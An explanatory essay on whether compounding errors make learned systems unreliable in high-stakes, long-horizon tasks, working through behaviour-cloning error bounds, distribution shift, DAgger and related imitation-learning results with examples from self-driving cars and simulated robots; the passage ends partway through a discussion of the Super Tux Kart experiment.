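# Does error compounding make learned systems unreliable in high-stakes use from the outset?

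## What does it mean for errors to compound, and why would it matter when the stakes are high?

Errors compound when early mistakes persist or make later ones more likely, so that a system's total error grows with the number of decisions it makes. The problem is old in robotics and self-driving vehicles, and people now raise it about language models and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). All of these are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training can make a system accurate on cases like those it trained on, but a system that acts in many steps also meets cases that its own earlier mistakes created. Some people therefore conclude that nobody should trust learned systems with long tasks where failure would do serious harm.

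### A car that learns by watching a driver

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a car built at the chip maker NVIDIA that steers by camera. A neural network turned each image from a front-facing camera into a steering command, at 30 frames a second. Each command is a *step*, meaning one decision in a sequence. In other systems a step may be a word, a call to a software tool or a line of a proof. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in the task, so a ten-minute drive at 30 commands a second has a horizon of 18,000. The *policy*, here the trained network, is the rule that picks an action based on what the system observes.

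The simplest way to train such a policy is *behaviour cloning*. An expert, in this case a human driver, does the task while a computer records what the cameras showed and what the driver did. The training program then adjusts the network until its command for each recorded image comes close to the driver's. The network gets no practice at driving. The *per-step error rate*, written ε, is the chance that a given step is wrong. (For steering, somebody has to fix a tolerance first, since no two commands agree to the last decimal.)

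In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described a problem with training ALVINN, an early network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Because the human driver drove well and kept to the middle of the road during training, the network never received an example of getting back there. Some 25 years later, Bojarski and colleagues faced the same problem and wrote that a car trained only on data from human drivers would "slowly drift off the road".

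Suppose the network steers slightly too far left, leaving the car twenty centimetres from the middle of the lane. The next image is slightly unlike those in the recordings, so the network's command is a little less reliable, and nothing ensures that it will steer the car back towards the middle. If it doesn't, the car moves farther out, where the images are even less like the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the general loop, in which unfamiliar situations make the policy less accurate and the lower accuracy leads to even less familiar situations.

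*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains the term with this same case, an expert who always drove near the centre of the road. Often the outside world causes the shift, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car trained in summer is driven in snow. In the drifting car, the policy's own actions cause the shift, and would do so even if the roads and weather stayed as they were in training.

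A cloned policy has two per-step error rates, one for the situations the expert met and one for the situations the policy brings about when it is in charge. A test on held-out recordings of the expert measures only the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) built their analysis in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* on the difference between the two. For ordinary behaviour cloning, their ε is an average over the expert's situations, while the cost they want to minimise adds up over the situations the policy itself meets. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts.

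### The arithmetic of a long task

Leave distribution shift aside for a moment. Suppose that ε is the same at every step, that an error at one step makes an error at another neither likelier nor less likely, and that the task succeeds only if every step is right. The chance of success is then

(1 − ε)^T

which is the same product that engineers use for a chain of components that must all work. An error rate of 1% sounds low. Over 100 steps it leaves a 37% chance of success, and over 500 steps 0.7%. To succeed 99% of the time over 1,000 steps, a system needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. There is a handy approximation behind that last figure: if a task has T steps and its users can tolerate a small probability of failure δ, then ε must be no more than roughly δ/T.

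*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps, where ε is the error rate per step. The chance of success falls to 50% at about 69 steps with a 1% error rate, and at about 693 steps with a 0.1% error rate. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks slight on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. LeCun (2024), a prominent critic of language models, used the same formula in lecture slides to argue that models which write piece by piece are doomed, whereas Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that short tests understate progress.

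Both uses depend on the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that the model fits real systems. He leaves open whether errors in a real system, with checks around it, are independent and unrecoverable.

The formula assumes that ε is constant, so step 500 is exactly as likely to go wrong as step 1. The chance of an error-free run falls only because longer runs have more steps where an error can occur. With the drifting car, the error rate itself rises as the car leaves the middle of the lane. These are different processes, and a system can suffer from either one without the other.

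### Chance, count and distance

According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a 1% error rate over 5,000 planned steps "compounds like compound interest", and that by the end, whether the answer is right is a matter of luck. His remark conflates three quantities: the chance of at least one error, the expected number of errors, and how far the system is from the right course.

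If the errors are independent, at least one error in 5,000 steps is almost certain, but (1 − ε)^T can't establish more than that. The expected number of errors is T × ε, here 50, and it grows linearly, so doubling the steps doubles the errors. Compound interest grows faster than that because earlier interest also earns interest. The two figures Hassabis gave aren't enough to determine how far the final plan would be from a good one, because the 50 errors might largely cancel out, or the first might ruin everything after it.

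Two systems can also have the same expected number of errors per run but different chances of an error-free run. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1% per step, the expected number is one. If errors are independent, about 63% of runs contain at least one. If errors cluster completely, so that one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 are flawless, the expected number is still one, but only 1% of runs contain any error. Someone who needs an error-free run would much prefer the clustered system, though its one bad run would be very bad. A buyer who knows only the per-step error rate ε can't tell which system is on offer.

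Bojarski and colleagues measured distance directly, using a simulator that recorded how far the car was from the centre of the lane. Whenever the distance passed one metre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back in its correct position. The score counted each intervention as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave an "autonomy" of 90%. At 30 commands a second, the car would receive 18,000 commands in that time. Many more of them may also have been slightly off, but they don't affect the score if the car stays within one metre of the centre. Resetting the car keeps one excursion from running into the next, so excursions can be counted fairly, but it also hides how far the car would have strayed without help.

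### How fast errors can grow

Suppose the network pushes the car one millimetre to the left on every step. How far off course the car ends up depends on what happens to the errors from earlier steps. The table shows four possibilities, using invented numbers.

| Growth | What becomes of earlier errors | Off course after 100 steps | Off course after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Each step removes a tenth of the existing offset | 1 cm | 1 cm |
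| Linear | They stay as they are | 10 cm | 1 m |
| Quadratic | Each also turns the car a little, so that it keeps moving left | 5 m | 500 m |
| Exponential | Each step enlarges the existing offset by 1% | 17 cm | 2 km |

The policy makes the same mistake in every row. Under bounded growth, it errs on all thousand steps and the car is still only a centimetre from where it should be, so a high error count need not mean a bad outcome. In this example, exponential growth starts out milder than quadratic growth, so a developer who tested the car for only a hundred steps would wrongly judge quadratic growth to be the worse of the two.

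*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) writes the extra cost of a cloned policy, compared with the expert's, as at most C(H) · ε, where H is the horizon, ε is the error on the expert's situations, and C(H) measures how quickly error compounds in the task. If each mistake adds a fixed cost and has no later effect, C(H) grows in proportion to the horizon. It can also grow with the square of the horizon, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* with a bound for policies that only copy an expert. In some control problems, it can double with each step. Two tasks with the same per-step error rate can therefore have vastly different extra costs.

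Some measures of error have an upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, and a run of T steps cannot contain more than T wrong ones, so the count of wrong steps may grow quadratically at first but must then level off. The distance between the learner's path and the expert's has no such limit. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines the compounding error problem in terms of this distance, with small errors pushing the learner off course until its path differs from the expert's by far more than its errors in situations the expert encountered would suggest.

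They also give an odd example of bounded growth, comparing several learned policies with purely random commands in a simulated system whose disturbances die out by themselves. The random commands produced larger errors at the start, but those errors did not accumulate, and the random commands ended up doing better than every learned policy tested. Because they built the system to be hard to imitate, the result doesn't show how learned policies usually perform. It does show that being accurate at each step is different from staying on course.

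### Where the stakes come in

*High-stakes use* is use in which one failure, or very few, would be unacceptable. Higher stakes raise the success rate a system needs, which shortens the tasks it can take on, but they don't change how errors compound. A system with an error rate of 0.1% per step, whose errors are independent and never repaired, can handle nearly 700 steps if its users accept a 50% chance of success. It can handle about 10 if they require 99%, and only one if they require 99.9%. A system that seems well suited to long tasks when a 50% chance of success is enough may therefore be almost useless in an operating theatre.

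The argument from compounding applies only to tasks that have both many steps and high stakes, and some tasks have only one of these. A program that reads one scan and returns one diagnosis takes a single step. A wrong answer may kill the patient, but there is no later step for the error to affect, so the chance of a right answer is 1 − ε and compounding is not a reason to distrust the program. Ross and colleagues trained policies to steer a car in a racing video game, where errors can compound over a long series of decisions without hurting anyone.

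### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case against learned systems in such tasks runs as follows.

1. The task has many steps.
2. Each step carries some chance of error that training cannot remove.
3. Errors persist, or make later errors likelier.
4. Nothing catches the errors in time.
5. The use tolerates almost no failure.

Therefore the system is unreliable for that use.

The argument that compounding errors make learned systems unreliable requires that training cannot reduce the error rate per step to roughly δ/T, where δ is the tolerated probability of failure over the whole task and T is the number of steps. This is a much stronger claim than that training never brings the error rate to zero, since a rate of 1 in 100,000 still allows 99% success over 1,000 steps. Whether the stronger claim is true may depend on the task.

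The premise about persistence covers two claims, one stronger than the other. If errors only persist, the error rate ε stays constant and the formula (1 − ε)^T applies. If they also make later errors more likely, the system is less reliable than the formula implies, and a developer who measured ε on an expert's recordings will have been too optimistic. The premise that nothing catches errors in time concerns the arrangements around a system as much as the system itself. Those arrangements might include a person with a hand on the wheel, or a program that tests code before anyone runs it. The words "in time" matter because a check that comes after an irreversible error, one that no later action can repair, is too late.

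The number of steps and the tolerance for failure are features of the job, so they would also be a problem for a human or a conventional machine doing it. Only the claims about leftover error and what it leads to could show that *learned* systems have a special difficulty. Any of these premises could be false while the others are true, so the next sections test them one at a time, starting with how fast errors grow under behaviour cloning.

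### Two readings of "from the outset"

The claim that compounding makes learned systems unreliable from the outset may mean that they are unreliable by nature. The fault would then lie in learning from data itself, and neither more training nor longer experience would fix it. A single learned system with a sound record on long, demanding tasks would refute this claim in its strict form. *Physical AI* also gives some reason to doubt it. The survey advises readers to trace failures of imitation to gaps in the data, the length of the action sequences, training choices and distribution shift in use, rather than to supervised learning itself. Developers can do something about most of these causes. The survey offers a judgement rather than a proof, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think the flaw is built in.

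"From the outset" can also mean from the first real use, before anyone can learn from failures there. Engineers often make systems reliable by learning from their failures. The makers of a self-driving car, for example, can put a person behind the wheel, collect the moments when the car strays, and train on them. When even one failure is unacceptable, developers can't learn this way from real use, so they need other evidence that the system will work the first time.

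In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a related concern about giving very capable AI systems the right aims. He does not call the problem impossible for someone with a hundred years and the unlimited retries that science usually has, but he fears that people will have to get it right "on the first critical try". The essay is about the aims of AI systems rather than the accumulation of small errors, so it is not evidence about compounding. Errors in high-stakes use present the same difficulty, though, because there is no chance to try again.

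The two readings require different evidence. If a car drives safely after ten years of corrected mistakes, then learned drivers are not unreliable by nature. But the car had to make those mistakes first, so its present record doesn't show that a learned system would be reliable from the outset in a use where such mistakes would be unrecoverable.

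## How fast do errors grow when a machine only copies an expert?

How fast errors grow under behaviour cloning depends on assumptions about the expert, the policies available to the learner, and the system it controls. In favourable conditions, a longer task is no harder to copy than a short one. Ross and Bagnell's quadratic result needs the fewest assumptions, so it is a good starting point.

### Where the square comes from

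A task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In driving, the cost might be 0 in the lane and 1 off the road. In the situations the expert encounters, the learner's error rate at step t is ε_t, which can vary from step to step. These rates average ε over the task, so they add up to Tε. Ross and Bagnell's argument for their bound has three stages.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert could have met. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
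2. After that mistake the recordings offer no guidance. At worst the learner pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at each of the T − t steps that remain. That makes T − t + 1 steps, which is never more than T.
3. Multiplying the chance of each first mistake by the most it can cost, and adding over all steps, gives an extra cost of at most T × (ε_1 + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a first mistake can spoil.

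With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, T²ε is 10, so the learner may on average lose the equivalent of ten steps out of 100. If the error rate were also 0.001 in the situations the learner brings about itself, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or 0.1. Ross and colleagues designed their training method, DAgger, to get close to this linear figure by having the expert label situations that the learner's own actions produced.

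By the first step of the argument, the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert during the run is at most Tε, here 10%. If a single departure would be a disaster, this is the relevant bound, and it grows linearly with the length of the run. Quadratic growth matters when harm accumulates after a mistake, as it does for a car that leaves the road and stays off it. Where the first mistake is fatal, there are no later errors to count, so quadratic growth adds less to the case against learned systems in high-stakes use than one might expect.

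The bound also stops being informative quite early. The loss on a run can't exceed T, and T²ε exceeds T once the task is longer than 1/ε steps. At an error rate of 0.001, that happens after 1,000 steps. For the ten-minute drive of 18,000 steering commands, the bound is informative only if fewer than one command in 18,000 is wrong.

### Can things really get that bad?

Errors can grow with the square of the task's length, at least in tasks built to show it. Ross and colleagues cite a 2010 example in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's cost, plus T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average error rate per step. This is the average cost of a learner that matches the expert on most runs but, with probability εT, incurs the full cost at every step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, nine runs in ten are as good as the expert's and the tenth is bad from beginning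 to end, so the average extra cost is 10 if the expert's own cost is zero. All of the learner's error falls on the first step, where a mistake does the most damage. If the error rate is the same at every step, the same reasoning gives an extra cost of at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, or about 5, which is still quadratic in T.

An older example, from Kääriäinen in 2006, concerns the prediction of sequences. The learner trains to predict each output from the correct previous output and gets it wrong with probability ε. In use nobody supplies the correct previous output, so the learner works from its own. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of mistakes over T outputs as

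T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

A sequence of two symbols, in which each symbol determines the next, produces exactly this formula. If the learner's last symbol was wrong, its next one will be wrong too, unless another slip happens to correct it. The chance of being wrong at step t is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. With an error rate ε of 1%, that chance is 1% at the first step, 9% at the tenth and 43% at the hundredth, and it levels off at 50%, which is no better than guessing. The expected number of mistakes is the sum of these chances over all steps.

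| Length of sequence | Mistakes if each previous output is correct (Tε) | Mistakes when the learner uses its own outputs | Ross and Bagnell's bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

As the sequence lengthens from 10 to 100 outputs, the number of mistakes grows about 55-fold, which is faster than the length but slower than its square. From 100 to 1,000 outputs, it grows about 17-fold. After that, growth is close to linear, because half the outputs are already wrong and the error rate can't rise much further. By then, the bound exceeds the number of outputs in the sequence.

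Unlike the drifting car, this learner never receives an unfamiliar input. Both symbols occur throughout its training, and it is as likely to slip at step 100 as at step 1. After a slip, it still applies what it learned correctly, but to a wrong input. Persistent errors can therefore produce quadratic growth even if they never make the policy less accurate.

### When a longer task needs no more demonstrations

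For some years the quadratic bound made behaviour cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that, under certain conditions, the guarantee does not depend on the horizon. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for models that write text piece by piece, which it treats as a special case of behaviour cloning.

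The result depends on how the policy is trained. A policy that gives a probability to every possible action can be trained with the *logarithmic loss*, which on each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Adding the losses over a demonstration is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a low total means that the policy would have been likely to make the expert's whole series of choices. Training therefore favours the policy under which complete demonstrations are most probable, even though it proceeds step by step.

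Two further conditions apply. The *policy class*, meaning all the policies the learner could end up with by adjusting its parameters, must contain the expert's own policy. The class must also stay manageable as the task gets longer, which it does if one set of parameters serves every step. With n demonstrations and a class of N policies, the guarantee is then

D² ≤ 2 ln(100N) / n

with 99% confidence. D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and here it compares complete runs by the learner with complete runs by the expert. The horizon T appears nowhere in the formula. (Real networks have infinitely many possible settings, and for them the proof replaces N with a measure of how rich the class is.)

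If the expert is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run is at most D². With a class of a million policies and a task whose total score is between 0 and 1, about 3,700 demonstrations are then enough to guarantee that the learner loses at most 0.01 of the score, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step had separate parameters, with a million possibilities per step, the same guarantee would take about 277,000 demonstrations for 100 steps, and more for longer tasks.

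If the learner can earn up to 1 point at every step, the maximum total is T, and the bound on its loss must also be multiplied by T. With 3,700 demonstrations, the learner may lose 1 point out of 100 on the short task and 100 out of 10,000 on the long one. This bound grows linearly with T, while the older one grows with the square of T.

This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who hold the error rate ε fixed while the task length T grows. If a model uses the same parameters at every step, a demonstration of a longer task contains more examples to learn from, so the same number of demonstrations may give a lower error rate. If ε falls in proportion to 1/T, then T²ε grows only in proportion to T.

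The guarantee is weaker for experts who act partly at random. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the learner has to estimate probabilities, which is harder than identifying a fixed rule. The guarantee then limits the lost score by D instead of D². Because D is a small fraction, this limit is much looser, and the number of demonstrations needed rises from 3,700 to about 370,000. That number still doesn't depend on the horizon if the task is scored as a whole. But with reward at every step, keeping the total loss below a fixed amount takes demonstrations in proportion to T², compared with T for a deterministic expert.

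Foster, Block and Misra also tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the length of the task and measured how far the cloned policy fell short of the expert. For the walker, the shortfall did not depend on the task's length, and for the Atari game it shrank slightly as the task got longer. Results from two simulated tasks can't establish a general rule, but they refute the idea that a cloned policy must fall further short of the expert on longer tasks.

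### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The condition that the policy class contains the expert is hard to satisfy. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that experts often use richer representations than the learner has. A human driver remembers the cyclist who disappeared behind a lorry, while a policy that sees only the current image cannot. A small language model trained to copy a large one has the same difficulty, as does any model of limited size trained on internet text. Researchers call the failure of this condition *misspecification*.

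Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error then depends on the horizon again. In their examples, some policy in the class has a small squared distance from the expert over complete runs, but training with the logarithmic loss picks a different policy, whose squared distance is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to T. If the best available policy had a squared distance of 0.0001, the policy that training picks in a 1,000-step task might have one of about 0.1 (ignoring constants). Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, because training picks the worse policy even with unlimited data.

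The logarithmic loss is infinite if a policy gives zero probability to something the expert did. Suppose the best available policy copies the expert almost perfectly but gives zero probability to one action that the expert takes once in a million runs. As soon as that action appears in the data, training will reject the policy for one that gives every action some probability, even if that one is poor everywhere.

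Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better method could avoid the problem. In principle it could, since the demonstrations contain enough information to find a policy nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever the horizon, but the known method for finding it is too slow to be practical. For methods that add up a loss for each step, they prove that the best possible worst-case factor is roughly T. This limit also applies to the step-by-step losses used in methods that consult the expert during training. For one simplified family of text models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. When there are only two possible symbols, developers can divide the factor by any fixed number by using more computation.

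All of this concerns worst cases. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors compound in simulation, using a walker, a dog and a humanoid. The experts could see the full state of the simulated body, but the learners had to copy them from only the three most recent observations, which may not reveal everything the expert knew. Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs for each horizon and task, and divided the shortfall by both the horizon and the average error in predicting the expert's actions. If errors did not compound, this ratio should have stayed flat as the horizon grew. It rose strongly for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger.

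Foster, Block and Misra had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification, rather than a shortage of demonstrations, may be the more fundamental reason why the horizon matters for behaviour cloning. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing two sets of experiments that may differ in other ways. An experiment that changed only what the learner can see would be stronger evidence.

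In their theory, error growth also depends on how one situation leads to the next. Suppose a sensor misreports the situation with a small probability q at each of T steps. If each situation follows from the last by a fixed rule, a learner with enough memory can use earlier readings to correct a bad one, and its distance from the expert need not grow beyond roughly q, however long the task. If each situation is instead drawn afresh at random, earlier readings don't help, and the distance grows in proportion to qT until it reaches its maximum. Song and colleagues point out that this second kind of task is easy for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, because the task amounts to T separate one-step problems. The learner can't reproduce what a better-informed expert does, but it may still do about as well as anyone could with the same sensor.

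### When actions are continuous

Everything so far assumes that a step is either right or wrong. That works for words and chess moves but not for steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a curve from n exact samples. The learner can get to within about 1/n of the curve on average, but it will almost never produce exactly the right value. If every inexact value counts as an error, the error rate ε is 1 and the T²ε bound is useless. Counting a command as right if it falls within some tolerance doesn't help, because errors smaller than the tolerance can still grow.

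They then show that such errors can grow exponentially even in a setting that looks safe. The systems they study are stable: if two copies start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the gap between them shrinks exponentially. The same is true when the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in the situation produces only a small change in the command. Yet if the learner's policy is also smooth, has no memory and uses either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere, there are tasks in which its error in use over T steps is at least about 1.05^T times its error on the expert's situations. That factor is roughly 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth continues up to a limit set by how sharply the policy's commands can change from one situation to the next.

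The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and should come to rest with both at zero. Near the resting point, the demonstrations contain only displacements in y, for which the two systems and their experts behave identically. The two experts would respond differently to a displacement in x, but the demonstrations don't show those responses.

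Without any control, both systems would settle down. In one of them, this happens because x and y act on each other. The expert's response to y cancels y's effect on x, so a learner that copies this response removes what kept x from growing. It then needs the right response to x as well. With one choice of the constants in the proof, x is multiplied at each step by (1.5 + a) in one system and by (a − 0.875) in the other, where a is the strength of the learner's response to x. The first expert uses a = −1.5 and the second a = 0.875, and each brings x to zero in one step in its own system. In the other expert's system, either value makes x grow 2.375-fold per step. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, but x still grows by about 19% per step in both systems, reaching about 5,400 times its starting size after 50 steps.

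The learner also cannot avoid a small displacement in x, because some runs begin with a command it can only approximate. It could respond more weakly to y and let the system settle by itself, but then it would no longer imitate the expert in the situations it was shown.

A better training algorithm does not avoid this problem if it still produces a simple policy of this kind. The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, even if the method is also given the cost function. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore treats the result as a reason to change how the policy acts and what data developers collect. Knowing how the system responds to commands would also help, because a developer could then rule out any policy that makes the system unstable.

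Simchowitz and colleagues show that the construction no longer works if the policy can have memory, react abruptly, or vary its randomness with the situation. A policy with memory, for instance, might try a command, see what happens to x, and work out which system it is in. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates commands by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning, and committing to several commands at a time (action chunking) helped further. With ordinary cloning, the error in use rose during training while the error on held-out expert data fell, so a developer who watched only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving.

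However, Simchowitz and colleagues find that a broad class of smooth policies whose randomness varies with the situation still makes large errors, though only in very rare runs. The average error is therefore much lower, which is more reassuring for a robot that sorts parcels than for one that performs surgery.

Better demonstrations can help too. Ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the data cover small displacements in every direction and the expert reliably steers back from them. The error in use is then at most the error on the expert's data (plus a term for poorly covered situations) multiplied by a factor that grows linearly with T and also depends on the number of dimensions and the strength of the expert's corrections. Small random disturbances to the expert's commands can produce such data. Pomerleau's driver kept to the middle of the road, so the data did not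 cover these displacements.

### When the system is unstable

Some systems do not settle down if left alone, such as a broom balanced upright on a hand, which falls over unless the hand keeps moving. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in systems like this the error can double at every step, even though the expert keeps everything steady, until it reaches the largest value the error measure allows. At that rate, an error grows about a thousandfold in ten steps and a millionfold in twenty. Every method that learns only by watching the expert fails on some system of this kind, even if it uses memory, abrupt reactions or elaborate randomness.

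The result requires a system with enough dimensions, although the number required grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. In some one-dimensional unstable systems, richer policies still work. The result also concerns demonstrations that leave some directions unexplored. The guarantee for well-spread demonstrations doesn't require the system to be stable without control, so a developer with an unstable system and a skilled expert can still use them. Without such demonstrations, the learner needs more than watching, such as practice on the system or corrections from the expert.

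### What a worst-case bound predicts

The table lists the assumptions and the error growth they lead to. Some results are upper bounds that hold for every task meeting the assumptions. Others show only that errors grow this fast in at least one such task.

| Assumptions | Growth with the horizon T | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are right or wrong; ε measured in the expert's situations | Extra cost up to T²ε | Ceiling, reached in some tasks |
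| Logarithmic loss, shared parameters, class contains the expert; task scored as a whole | None | Ceiling |
| The same, with a deterministic expert and reward at every step | Linear | Ceiling |
| Class does not contain the expert; training adds up a loss for each step | Squared distance from the expert roughly T times that of the best available policy | Some tasks go this badly |
| Continuous actions, stable system, simple smooth policy | Error multiplied by at least about 1.05^T, up to a limit | Some tasks go this badly |
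| Continuous actions, well-spread demonstrations, expert who corrects displacements | Error multiplied by a factor linear in T | Ceiling |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, demonstrations that miss some directions | Error multiplied by about 2^T, up to a limit, for any method that only watches | Some tasks go this badly |

A ceiling on cost lets a developer guarantee performance, provided that its assumptions hold, but the guarantee may be very hard to meet. To guarantee from T²ε alone that a ten-minute drive adds no more than one step's worth of cost, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 324 million. At that rate and 30 images a second, a developer would expect to see one mistake in about 3,000 hours of recorded driving. A car that misses this target may still drive well, because the calculation assumes that it never recovers from a mistake, and on most roads it can recover from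 most mistakes.

A bad case refutes any general claim that low error on demonstrations is enough, but a developer can't tell from it whether a particular robot resembles that case. Foster, Block and Misra found no error growth in Walker2d, which has continuous actions. *Physical AI* also reports that policies trained only on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. Developers can get better evidence about a given system by running the policy at several horizons and measuring how the errors grow, as Song and colleagues did, although the results cover only the conditions and lengths tested.

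## What has stopped errors from growing in robots and vehicles?

Pomerleau's network never learned to steer back to the middle of the road because the human driver never left it. One remedy is to let the network drift off course and have the driver show it how to return. This is *on-policy training*, which uses situations that the system's own actions produced. Robot developers also disturb the expert's actions on purpose, or have the policy commit to several actions at a time. How much on-policy training can help depends on how easily an expert could correct a mistake.

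### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in 2011. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert does the task, and the training program fits a first policy to the recordings, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. The policy does the task by itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
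4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the training program fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, after which the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

The expert's labels don't affect the run in progress. If the car is heading for a ditch, the expert labels the image "steer right", but the car still drives into the ditch, and the expert labels the images from there too. Over the rounds, the training data fills up with situations that a learned policy tends to get into. Each round also adds a smaller share of the total data, so the policy tends to change less between rounds, and the situations it meets in use come to resemble those it trained on.

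In the early rounds, the policy is so poor that it visits places a better one would never see. To reduce this, the expert can optionally control a random share of the steps, and that share shrinks as training goes on.

Ross and Bagnell had already found a way to train a learner on the situations its own actions lead to, but the method needed a separate policy for each step, trained in order. The ten-minute drive would require 18,000 policies. DAgger produces a single policy that is used at every step.

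### What one wrong action costs

The guarantee for this kind of training depends on a quantity called u, which is the most that one wrong action by the learner can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. It measures *recoverability*, or how well an expert could limit the cost of a mistake. As before, each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

Ross and colleagues derive their bound by imagining a series of runs. In the first run, the expert makes every decision. In the second, the learner makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest. In the third, the learner makes the first two, and so on, until the learner makes all T decisions.

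Neighbouring runs in this series differ in who decides at one step, say step t. Before that step the learner is in charge in both runs, so both are equally likely to reach any given situation. After it, the expert is in charge in both. If the learner picks the expert's action at step t, the two runs cost the same, and if it picks another, the cost rises by at most u. Write ε_t for the chance of a wrong action at step t, in the situations the learner itself reaches. Handing over that one decision then adds at most u × ε_t on average, and handing over all of them adds at most

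u × (ε_1 + … + ε_T) = uTε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if u is 1 and at most 0.5 if u is 5. A good driver needs perhaps a second to correct a car that is twenty centimetres off centre, however long the trip is, so u stays the same and the bound grows linearly with T.

If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, and every remaining step incurs the full loss. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes T × T × ε, which is no better than the T²ε of behaviour cloning.

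For the ten-minute drive, suppose a wrong command adds at most one second's worth of full cost, so u is 30. To keep the expected extra cost below one step's worth, the error rate must be below 1 in 540,000. That is demanding, but it allows an error rate 600 times higher than the 1 in 324 million that the quadratic bound required.

However, the ε in uTε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, rather than those the expert reaches. Behaviour cloning does nothing to keep that rate low, but DAgger does, within limits. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the bound, up to a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best single policy in the class on all the data collected so far. If no policy in the class can copy the expert in the unusual situations the learner reaches, that error stays high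 however many rounds follow. This may be why Song and colleagues still saw error grow somewhat with the horizon under DAgger when the learner could not see everything the expert saw.

The proof also assumes that the training loss has a single, well-behaved minimum, which is generally not true for large neural networks. The bound uTε limits only the average cost. Where any wrong action is a disaster, DAgger helps only by making wrong actions rarer.

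### A kart, a platform game and some handwriting

Ross and colleagues tried the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A human with a joystick provided the demonstrations and labels. The learner was very simple by present standards. It set the steering five times a second, using a weighted sum of the colours in a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels.

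With behaviour cloning, more laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike and contained little about how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points in each round. Its policy almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall after 15. An earlier on-policy method, which switched at random between the policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

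A lap has about 1,000 steps, so even with u equal to 1, the theorem's guarantee requires on the order of a thousand rounds, far more than the fifteen used here. The method did much better than its guarantee, perhaps because the kart's track was an easy case. The game also simplified recovery by returning a fallen kart to the middle of the track.

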